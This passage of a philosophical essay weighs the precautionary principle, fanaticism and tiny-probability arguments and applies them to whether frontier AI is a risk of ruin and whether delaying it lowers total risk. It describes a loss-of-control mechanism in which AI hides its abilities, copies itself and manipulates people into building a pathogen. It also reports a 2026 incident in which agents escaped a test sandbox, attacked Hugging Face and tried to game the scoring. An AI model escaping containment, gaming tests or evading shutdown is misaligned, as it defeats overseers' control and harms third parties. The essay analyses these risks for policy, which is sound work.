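Grouping can also matter for precautions. Suppose 10,000 laboratories could each install a seal that lowers the risk of a ruinous leak by 1 in 10 million. Together the seals would lower the risk by about 1 in 1,000, but a director who ignored any change in risk smaller than 1 in a million would conclude that her own seal made no difference.

Applying the threshold to policies therefore helps when one authority controls many similar acts, but it isn't a general solution. For the million acts, it is simpler to compare expected loss with benefit. If extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, a one-in-a-million risk of it has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths, and an act that carries this risk needs a larger benefit. The regulator can apply this test to one act or to all of them without deciding where a policy begins and ends. She can also keep a ceiling on the total risk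 of ruin, because small risks count toward the total even when each is below the threshold.

### Limiting the loss

Using a finite loss means assuming a limit on how bad an outcome can be. This is natural if only people alive today count, since a disaster can't kill more people than there are. The limit is harder to justify when future generations also count, because there may be no clear limit to how many people could live.

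One way to set a limit anyway is to let each additional death count for less than the one before. Suppose a billion deaths score 0.9 for badness and extinction scores 1. A government must choose between a certain billion deaths and an 89% chance of extinction, which would kill 8 billion. The certain deaths score 0.9 and the gamble scores 0.89, so the government would choose the gamble, even though its expected number of deaths is about seven times higher. Beckstead and Thomas object to theories of this kind because they encourage extreme risk-taking when outcomes are very bad, which a precautionary principle is meant to discourage.

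A limit on total value causes another problem, which Wilkinson calls the Egyptology objection. How much a new benefit adds would depend on how close the world already is to the limit, so whether someone should risk a little to help more people today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Beckstead and Thomas similarly point out that, with such a limit, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would be a trivial achievement if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago.

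These objections don't apply to someone who counts every life equally and uses a finite estimate of how many lives would be lost to extinction, because she can treat this particular loss as finite without claiming that value has an upper limit. But nobody knows how large the loss would be, and estimates that include future generations can differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Demanding a credible mechanism

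One can exclude the mugger without choosing a probability by requiring a credible account of how the ruin would happen, as Gardiner does when he demands realistic outcomes and Resnik does with his test of plausibility. The mugger describes no mechanism. The story that a ban on fossil fuels would lead to nuclear war does describe one, but its advocates would have to support each step with evidence. This requirement is probably the best first filter because it can remove most of the invented scenarios that would otherwise cancel one another, though it would also have missed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons.

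Requiring a credible mechanism doesn't by itself stop tiny probabilities from taking over, however. We understand how an asteroid could end civilization, but if that happens once in 100 million years, the chance of it happening tomorrow is about 1 in 37 billion. A government that required only a credible mechanism and treated the loss as infinite would have to give up everything else today to build shelters. If it instead counted the loss as 8 billion lives, the expected toll would be 80 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, removing the risk completely would be worth at most $800 million a year.

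### The paradox behind these problems

The difficulties with thresholds and limits are examples of a more general result. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999. Every swap looks excellent. But after 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10 to the power of 50,000 years with a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and its owner almost certainly dies that night.

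A theory is reckless if it implies that every exchange, and therefore the whole series, is worth making. It then implies that any certain gain, however good, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. A theory is timid if it implies that one of the exchanges isn't worth making, because a tiny reduction in the probability of a gain then outweighs an enormous increase in its size. The only other possibility is an intransitive theory, on which every ticket is better than the one before it but the last isn't better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or intransitive.

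All of these are unattractive. Reckless theories let tiny chances of infinite gains outweigh certain finite ones. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite number of happy years is better than 100 years for certain, the same chance of living forever must be better too. Reckless theories also imply that some gambles are better than any of their possible results. One such gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Whatever the player wins, she would rather exchange it for another try.

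Timid theories rule out trades that seem obviously good. Beckstead and Thomas start with a plan that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. They then change it so that, within that 10%, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. The next version saves 100,000 or 998, with the same odds. Each change looks like a large improvement. After 1,000 changes, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory may imply that this final plan is not better than the first.

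A person can't easily avoid recklessness by being unsure which theory is right. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theory that limits value and 1% confident in one that doesn't, and she combines them by expected utility. As the stakes grow, only the second theory's contribution keeps growing, so her choices will be reckless even though she thinks recklessness is probably a mistake. Beckstead and Thomas note that some people will see this as a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

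Wilkinson accepts the reckless option, at least for moral decisions. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can save one person from malaria for certain, or can fund research with a tiny chance of eventually making infinitely many happy lives possible. Most people find choosing the research absurd, but Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. That finding also counts against dismissing a 1% risk of ruin because it feels negligible.

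Wilkinson also offers a dilemma for people who reject fanaticism. Suppose somebody says that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 for certain. If she allows that such a chance can be better than saving one life for certain, then multiplying the numbers of lives by 1,000 would change her ranking, although the choice has the same structure and each life matters as much as before. If she says that it is never better than any certain benefit, however small, then there must be two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one is better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Wilkinson thinks either answer is harder to accept than fanaticism.

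This is a strong argument, but it doesn't establish that avoiding ruin always comes first. Wilkinson's principle is that for any probability, however tiny, some finite gain is large enough to be worth pursuing. A particular finite gain or loss need not be decisive at every probability. If extinction would mean the loss of a fixed number of lives, even someone who accepts Wilkinson's principle may ignore the risk when its probability is low enough.

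The same limit applies to the devil's series. A version about losses would start with one certain death, and each step would multiply the deaths by 10 and lower the probability by a thousandth of its value. The deaths would pass 8 billion at the tenth step, when the probability would still be 99%. Before the probability became tiny, the deaths would have to far exceed what any disaster on Earth could cause, even counting future generations. Someone judging a risk of ruin therefore doesn't have to solve the paradox first, as long as she uses a finite estimate of the loss.

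### When an argument from ruin is fanatical

We can test whether an argument is fanatical by lowering the probability and seeing whether the conclusion ever changes. Suppose an activity would save a million lives but might cause extinction. The table shows the expected lives lost and the choice with the higher expected value, using the same invented figure of 100 trillion future lives.

| Probability of extinction | Counting people alive today | Also counting future lives | Treating extinction as an infinite loss |
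|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million: refuse | 1 trillion: refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000: accept | 1 billion: refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008: accept | 100: accept | Refuse |

Only the last column shows fanatical reasoning, because there the answer is the same for every probability above zero. At 1%, the case for refusing doesn't require an infinite loss, a special rule for ruin or any opinion about future generations, so it is a mistake to call it a Pascal's wager. At 1 in 100,000, the answer depends on how much future lives count, and people can disagree about that without being fanatical.

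But if the estimate of future lives is large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion risk could justify refusing the activity. This reasoning has much the same weakness as fanaticism, though it isn't strictly fanatical, since a still lower probability would change the answer. Nobody can measure a probability that small, and refusing the activity might raise the risk of extinction by just as much. Manson's objection is strongest here. An argument for precaution against ruin therefore needs a probability large enough for the evidence to show that the activity is more dangerous than refusing it.

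The forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* defends concern about AI in this way. Whether the defense succeeds depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is and how good the evidence for that estimate is.

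## Whether frontier AI counts as a risk of ruin

Frontier AI has too many uses to classify as a whole. People use the same model to summarize insurance claims, look for weaknesses in a power company's software and plan experiments with viruses. Taleb and colleagues applied their ruin test to genetically modified crops and nuclear power in 2014, so anyone who extends it to AI has to decide which of these uses could cause a loss that humanity can't recover from.

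### Ordinary uses and dangerous ones

Most harm from AI is local or correctable. A bank whose software wrongly refuses loans can change the software and compensate the customers. Even after much larger accidents, people would still be around to learn from them. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts thought cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure were the most likely causes. Governments can handle events of that size with cost-benefit analysis, as they do air crashes.

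Helping people make weapons that could kill millions and developing systems that could escape human control both need a closer look. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, concludes that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes, but a catastrophe isn't necessarily ruin. Europe recovered even from the Black Death. The risk from a pathogen designed with AI would be systemic and could have a very fat tail, but the pathogen would bring ruin only if it were far worse than any known plague.

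Ordinary uses of AI may also add up to a risk of ruin. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, borrows a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt event that somebody with central control can trigger, such as a nuclear war. An accumulative risk builds up as AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military and makes them more fragile, until some shock makes them fail together. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Chlorofluorocarbons did their damage in a similar way, so accumulative risk deserves monitoring. But financial crises aren't ruin, and anyone who thinks ordinary AI systems could together cause ruin must explain why people couldn't rebuild afterwards.

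### A stated mechanism

The weakest part of the case against modified crops was its explanation of how they could end civilization. Writers on AI have explained in much more detail how AI could do so. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes the control problem, whether people can stop or change a system, from the alignment problem, whether the system does what people intend. People can correct a misaligned system if they can still control it, so the article treats misalignment combined with loss of control as the catastrophic case.

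| Step | How it could happen | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build systems far more capable than people | AI speeds up research on better AI | Each improvement may be harder than the last |
| A system pursues a goal that harms people | Designers fail to specify exactly what they want | Designers may get better at this |
| People can't shut the system down | It copies itself, hides its abilities or runs services people depend on | Copies need a lot of computing power, which people might cut off |
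| It kills or permanently disempowers humanity | It designs a pathogen and gets people to make it | Making and spreading a pathogen is difficult |

Many prominent researchers take the first step seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) addresses the possibility that AI research by AI systems would reinforce itself, and its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Their involvement makes the idea hard to dismiss as outsiders' speculation, though it doesn't prove the idea correct.

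The last step is the most speculative. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project suggests a superintelligent system could trick someone into building and releasing a virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests it could use an automated laboratory instead. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that every ingredient, temperature and step has to be right, and that if making a working organism were easy, designing drugs would be too.

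Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. This is fair against anyone who says only that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everybody, because ruling out any particular scenario would not refute that claim. But people can test parts of the earlier steps in the argument, for example by checking whether AI systems leave the environments their developers put them in.

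The companies' conduct suggests that the weapons risk isn't purely hypothetical either. Scripps News mentions an Anthropic report on researchers who used its model Claude to help with work on viruses and toxins. Anthropic also withheld a model called Mythos, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters took this as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two later Anthropic models. These decisions show that a company and a government thought some capabilities were too dangerous to share freely, but not that anyone could use those capabilities to end civilization.

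### Spread and loss of containment

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could game it.

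The incident is good evidence for two parts of the mechanism. Containment failed at a leading company, and the harm spread to an organization that had no part in the test. The incident also shows that a developer can't assume that agents fail independently. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of misbehaving, about 12 would misbehave on average, and it would be practically impossible for 700 to do so. Agents that share messages or a training flaw can go wrong together.

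But the attack did no irrecoverable harm, and investigators could reconstruct what happened. The agents were trying to do well on a hacking test, not to take power, and an attack is less surprising in that setting. The incident also doesn't show whether people could shut down a much more capable system that resisted.

Since thirty years without early signs of disaster counted in favor of genetically modified crops, an early sign should count against AI. How much it should count depends on how often such incidents would happen even if developers were never going to lose control. Suppose an incident like this is three times as likely if developers will eventually lose control permanently as it is if they won't. Someone who started with a 2% probability of losing control should then raise it to about 6%. Someone who thinks careless testing would produce such incidents either way should hardly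 change their estimate.

### Irreversibility

Some losses of control are temporary, as the July incident was. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* likewise argues that humanity may have only one chance to get this right, since people who have lost control of a system can't correct it.

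Permanent loss of human control over AI would be an absorbing barrier, but whether people get only one chance to prevent it depends on how it happens. If capabilities grow slowly and systems fail in visible ways first, people may have many chances to correct them. The case for a single chance is strongest if capabilities jump suddenly or if a system can hide what it can do.

It is also unclear whether permanent disempowerment should count as ruin when nobody dies. A system might be beyond human control and still treat people well, which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* considers far from ideal but not catastrophic. Vredenburgh would widen the category to include a world in which AI systems take so many resources that most human lives are barely worth living. Both outcomes could be permanent, which is a reason to include them. But they may be less bad than extinction, and anyone who includes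 them in the probability of ruin should not multiply that probability by 8 billion deaths.

### Fat tails and unknown probabilities

There is no record of AI disasters from which to estimate a tail, but forecasts show the shape experts expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

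An event that kills 800 million people is 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50, but the panel's probability for it is only 62 times lower (1% rather than 62%). Between those two sizes, each doubling of the death toll lowers the probability by about 16% on average, compared with 75% under a power law with an exponent of 2. The two forecasts are only roughly comparable, because the 62% includes events that cause damage without killing anyone, and the 1% assumes slow progress. But if the experts are even approximately right, the worst events account for nearly all of the expected deaths.

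Nobody knows how likely frontier AI is to cause ruin. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, on the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said "nobody knows how to estimate it", but added that 10% didn't seem unreasonable. These remarks are compatible if the 10% expresses how worried he is rather than a measurement.

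### What the surveys are worth

The best-known estimates come from a series of surveys by the research organization AI Impacts. The main question is how likely progress in AI is to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes it. AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026.

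| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 people | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,489 people, across three wordings | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10%, mean about 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, slow AI progress | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% |
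| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, rapid AI progress | Expert panel | AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 | Median 10% |

Individual answers varied widely around the averages. In 2023 the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The paper also reports that 241 language models, given the same question, agreed much more closely, on about 10%. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because language models learn from what people have written, including arguments about this number.

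The two sets of surveys are also hard to compare. The expert panel gave no higher probabilities than the AI researchers, even though killing a tenth of humanity is easier than killing everyone. The two groups of respondents may differ, or the researchers may be thinking largely of disempowerment, which the panel's question leaves out.

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that employees of frontier AI companies were probably underrepresented. If worried people were more likely to reply, the results are too high. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't answer would have said 0%, the mean would fall from 18.2% to about 1.4%, and the median to zero. A mean of 1.4% is still far above the one-in-a-million risk per century from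 a ruinous asteroid, but it would come entirely from a small minority.

A more basic problem is that experts in building AI may not be experts in predicting its effects. In the same survey, the researchers' median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't fully understand this 56-year gap. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says that people underestimate how robust its methods are. That may be true of the sampling, but better sampling can't make the respondents' guesses accurate.

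Estimates from inside the companies are often higher. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% in an interview series by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade found participants through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania reports, admits that they aren't representative. This kind of selection can greatly affect estimates. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

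Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years and 8% found it not at all plausible. "Major risk" is vaguer than ruin and can mean much less, so the poll adds little evidence about whether frontier AI poses a risk of ruin.

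None of these surveys establishes a probability, but they show that concern about ruin is common among people who know the technology. That concern, a detailed mechanism and an early failure of containment are together enough to classify the development of systems that could escape human control as a credible risk of ruin. The evidence is weaker than for asteroids, because no comparable disaster has happened before, but stronger than for modified crops, because the steps towards ruin are clearer and one of them has partly occurred. AI help with mass-casualty weapons is a borderline case. Ordinary uses of AI fall outside the restricted principle unless someone can show how their effects would build up until recovery was impossible.

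### Narayanan, Kapoor and Tokson

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that history gives no basis for a probability. They hold that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They regard AI as a normal technology and think that societies can best deal with its risks through resilience.

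The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that their principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He also thinks people can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts, looking for a precedent for each, and multiplying the parts' probabilities. His precedents include computers beating people at chess and Go, an AI system that deleted data it was supposed to sort quickly, and other species dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

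This method shows which assumptions matter, but it doesn't narrow the answer much. Suppose one person gives a 50% chance of superhuman AI, a 20% chance that it is seriously misaligned, and a 10% chance that this leads to extinction. Multiplied together, these give a 1% chance of extinction. Another person looks at the same precedents and chooses 10%, 2% and 1%, which gives 1 in 50,000. The history of chess programs or invasive species doesn't show which of them is right, so Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against treating the figures as measurements.

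Their conclusion about policy doesn't follow so easily, because a government may not need to know which person is right. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, the measure is worth its cost when the risk is above about 1 in 800,000. Both people should support it, although their estimates differ by a factor of 500. It is harder to establish that the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and that figure is as uncertain as the others.

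Resilience has the same weakness as Wildavsky's version, because it depends on people surviving and repairing the damage. It works well against cyberattacks and fairly well against many pandemics, but it can't repair a permanent loss of control. Some forms of resilience, however, act before the damage is done. If secure laboratories and better-protected networks make the last step of the mechanism harder, they reduce the risk of ruin as well as ordinary harm, and people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on them.

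Tokson adds that policymakers should use maximin when a new technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. He bases this partly on the claim that a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. The share was between 38% and 51% in the 2023 survey, depending on the wording, and 51% in the 2024 survey, so any majority is narrow. More importantly, he grants that regulation might be unjustified if the lost innovation probably outweighs the harm prevented, which is a cost-benefit test that maximin leaves out. His argument is most convincing for modest measures such as the California bill he supports, which would have imposed basic safety requirements on frontier developers. The governor vetoed it soon afterwards.

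### Whether international law already requires precaution

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI. This argument works only if the precautionary principle applies beyond the environment, the principle requires action instead of merely permitting it, and the threat from AI is plausible enough to trigger the duty.

For the first point, the article cites treaties on chemicals and biotechnology that apply precaution to public health, and the Rio Declaration, which put human beings at the center of its concerns. For the second, it relies mainly on the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which in 2011 connected precaution with states' duty of due diligence. The tribunal held that this duty applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. In 2009 the European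 Court of Human Rights cited the principle when it found that Romania had violated residents' rights by failing to assess an industrial hazard properly. Human rights law also matters in practice because its courts and monitoring bodies can hear complaints about AI.

The article acknowledges authorities on the other side. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel in a dispute over genetically modified products observed that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a general principle of law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines precaution to the environment. In its 2010 judgment on pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach doesn't by itself reverse the burden of proof.

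The permissive reading has much stronger legal support. Trade judges have allowed states to base health measures on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A government that restricted dangerous AI systems and faced a trade complaint could therefore cite the many worried experts. A claim that it has a duty to restrict them would be much harder to win, because the clearest rulings concern pollution and industrial hazards.

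Even if states do have this duty, that wouldn't settle whether AI is a risk of ruin, because the Rio wording covers serious or irreversible damage, which includes many harms far smaller than ruin. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* also says that regulators shouldn't authorize AI products until their potential harms, including existential ones, are "fully understood". The World Charter for Nature has similar wording. No developer could meet that standard for any complicated product. A workable rule would have to specify which tests a system must pass.

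### One release or all of them

Vredenburgh doubts that the precautionary principle would lead to a ban on powerful AI, because what it requires depends on how many decisions people consider together. Each new system may be only slightly more capable than the last and add very little risk. Considered alone, it brings benefits, and its risk falls below any reasonable threshold for precaution. But the combined risk of all such decisions may be large enough to require caution. The principle doesn't specify whether to assess the decisions separately or together, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to assess them separately, given their record on climate change.

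Suppose developers release 500 increasingly capable systems, and each independently adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of ruin. The total risk is about 2.5%, but a regulator that intervenes only when a single release carries a risk of at least 1 in 1,000 would approve them all. Thresholds for farm chemicals and laboratory leaks have the same defect. A ceiling on the total risk would avoid it, provided that someone tracks the total.

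Keeping count may be easier for frontier AI than for chemicals as long as few companies can afford to build the most capable systems. It will get harder if costs fall, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* warns that the barriers are already falling fast. The releases also may not be independent. If the danger is that current alignment methods stop working above some level of capability, the first release above that level carries nearly all the risk, even if hundreds of less capable systems came before it. A regulator should then focus mainly on large jumps in capability.

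### Whether caution would cost little

Gardiner's rule supports maximin only if people care little about the gains they would give up. AI comes close to meeting his other conditions, since nobody has reliable probabilities or could accept the worst outcome. But his condition about gains is hard to meet, because people expect AI to produce new medicines, better public services and great wealth.

Suppose that very advanced AI would find cures that save 5 million lives a year (an invented figure), and that giving it up would mean going without them for 20 years. That would be a loss of 100 million lives, which hardly anyone would call small. The expert panel's estimates of the chance of catastrophe this century, between 2% and 10%, don't clearly imply a larger expected loss. If every catastrophe in those estimates killed just over 800 million people, the expected loss would be between 16 million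 and 80 million lives, fewer than the cures would save. If every one killed everyone alive today, it would be between 160 million and 800 million. Counting future generations would enormously strengthen the case for caution, but only for permanent catastrophes.

The nearly certain benefits of AI come from ordinary uses, which the restricted principle leaves alone. The benefits that only superhuman systems could bring are about as speculative as the dangers of those systems, so both should be held to the same standard of proof. Critics of regulation sometimes make the choice look easier than it is, as when the legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of agreement about existential risk.

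It also matters who would lose the gains, as it did with golden rice. Someone with an incurable disease may not be content with today's technology, even if a healthy person in a rich country is. So a permanent ban on advanced AI doesn't meet Gardiner's condition, and its defenders have to rely on estimates of the risk or on the loss of future generations. Precautions that leave most of the benefits in place, such as better containment for agents during tests, meet the condition much more easily. After the attack on Hugging Face, it would be hard to argue that better containment sacrifices too much.

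## Weighing a delay of frontier AI against the risks of delay

Delaying frontier AI to avoid ruin can itself lead to ruin. If governments delay it, people will be exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe and very capable AI might have reduced, and enforcing the delay could start a war. The paralysis objection, that the precautionary principle forbids the same precautions it requires, then applies even when the principle is restricted to risks of ruin.

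### Removing a threat or adding an intervention

Taleb and colleagues answer that governments should respond to a threat of ruin by taking things away, an approach they call *via negativa*. A government can stop the dangerous activity, or put barriers between the parts of a system so that a shock in one doesn't spread to the others. They warn against adding something new, because its side effects may cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

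In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (January 2020), Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb applied the precautionary principle to the coronavirus outbreak. They advised governments to restrict travel before anyone knew how contagious or deadly the virus was. They argued that early estimates of its spread would probably be too low, since a few "superspreaders" cause many of the infections and may not show up in the first data. Death rates would also look too low at first, because deaths come weeks after diagnosis. The advice didn't depend on getting these figures right, because reducing contact between people slows any contagious disease.

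Cutting travel removes connections, as the 2014 paper recommends. But Norman and colleagues also praised "correctly selected extraordinary interventions" and called for communities to monitor themselves, which is much closer to what the 2014 paper warns against. Travel restrictions need border checks and police, and people who can't work need money, so the same policy can count as a removal or an intervention, depending on whether one looks at the flights or the enforcement.

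The advice also relied on a weak claim about ruin. Norman and colleagues accepted that humanity would very probably survive any single pandemic, but argued that repeated exposure must eventually destroy it. That follows only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough over time. An ordinary cost-benefit argument would have been enough, since a few weeks of reduced travel do little harm compared with the deaths a pandemic could cause. If the number of infected travelers doubles every 5 days (an invented figure), cutting travel by 90% delays the arrival of a given number of infections by about 17 days, which is useful if hospitals and laboratories spend that time preparing.

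Halting AI can also be either kind of measure. A company that stops its own training run removes a source of risk without outside enforcement, but a worldwide halt would have to be enforced. According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. That would require inspecting data centers, watching researchers and punishing countries that cheat. Bostrom warns that this could push the world in a totalitarian direction, move the work into secret or military programs, or lead to conflict when one country accuses another of cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide humanity through the transition, and this is hard to describe as removing a source of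 risk.

So calling a halt "removal" doesn't show that it is safe. That depends on whether anything the halt adds could itself lead to ruin. One company's pause usually adds very little, but a ban that countries enforce against each other adds surveillance and a possible cause of war.

### When a delay lowers the total risk

We can compare these risks with a short calculation. Let *q* be the probability that AI causes ruin if developers build it now, and *r* the probability if they wait *T* years to build it. Let *b* be the yearly probability of ruin from everything else. Assume for the moment that if AI succeeds, it removes all the other risks.

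If developers build now, humanity survives with probability 1 − *q*. If they wait, humanity first has to get through *T* years of other dangers, which has a probability of (1 − *b*)ᵀ, and then has to survive the arrival of AI, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. Delay lowers the total risk of ruin if

(1 − *b*)ᵀ(1 − *r*) > 1 − *q*.

If a 10-year delay lowers the risk from AI from 10% to 8%, building now gives a 90% chance of survival, and waiting gives 92% multiplied by the chance of surviving the decade. Waiting is better only if the chance of surviving the decade is above 90/92, or about 97.8%, which means the annual risk during the delay, *b*, must be below about 0.22%.

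Published estimates of *b* differ enormously. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a study that puts the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a figure of about 1 in 1,000 a century for the risk from nuclear war, taken from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. In a simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a much higher figure of 0.1% a year, which comes from the economist Nicholas Stern. For each estimate, the table shows how much a 10-year delay would have to lower an AI risk of 10% to be worthwhile.

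| Yearly risk of ruin from other causes | Basis | AI risk must fall by more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | Natural causes only | 0.001 percentage points |
| 0.001% | Nuclear war only | 0.009 points |
| 0.1% | Stern's figure | 0.9 points |
| 0.22% | The break-even point in the example | 2 points |
| 1% | A far more dangerous world (invented) | 9.5 points |

With the low estimates, almost any improvement in safety justifies waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches this conclusion for a world whose only other dangers are natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage. It estimates that a year's delay would lower the risk from AI by about 1% and raise the natural risk by 0.0001%. Even if the 1% is relative, so that a 10% risk falls by only 0.1 percentage points, the gain is 1,000 times the loss. But this comparison leaves out engineered pandemics and any new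 dangers people may create during the delay.

The risk of war from enforcing a ban also belongs in *b*. If the other dangers total 0.1% a year, the delay in the example does more harm than good once enforcement adds more than about 0.12 percentage points a year. A voluntary pause would add almost no risk of war.

### What the calculation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that successful AI removes every other risk. A well-behaved AI might help prevent pandemics but leave governments with nuclear weapons. If it removed only half of the other risk, the break-even value of *b* would double to about 0.44% a year, because people who build early would still face the other half. If it removed none, any reduction in the risk from AI would justify waiting, as far as survival is concerned. So people have the most reason to hurry if they think the other risks are large and expect AI to remove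 them all.

The calculation also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, but Bostrom describes how it could do the opposite. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, developers may make a sudden leap when it ends, and society will have had no practice with the systems in between. If *r* is 11% instead of 8%, the delay makes matters worse whatever *b* is.

A further assumption is that everyone waits. If one country stops, a less careful rival might still build AI on the original schedule, with, say, a 12% risk of ruin. If the chance of that is 50%, the chance of survival is half of 88% plus half of 92%, or 90%, which is the same as if the country had never stopped. This figure doesn't count any other dangers.

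The restricted principle was attractive partly because it seemed to let governments act without knowing probabilities, but it loses that advantage when both building and waiting could lead to ruin. Maximin can't choose between them, because their worst outcomes are the same. The lexical rule, which minimizes the chance of ruin before considering anything else, requires this calculation. The result also depends heavily on the size of the AI risk. If *q* is 1% instead of 10%, and the delay again removes a fifth of it, the break-even value of *b* falls to 0.02% a year. With Stern's 0.1%, waiting is right if the AI risk is 10% but wrong if it is 1%, and expert estimates cover both.

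The decision becomes a little easier if people can reconsider the delay each year. Roughly, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than *b*. Surveys of how likely AI is to cause ruin don't measure that reduction, because they don't show how much a year of safety research achieves. Anyone who proposes a delay should also explain why researchers couldn't do the same work while development continues.

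### Economic growth and time spent in danger

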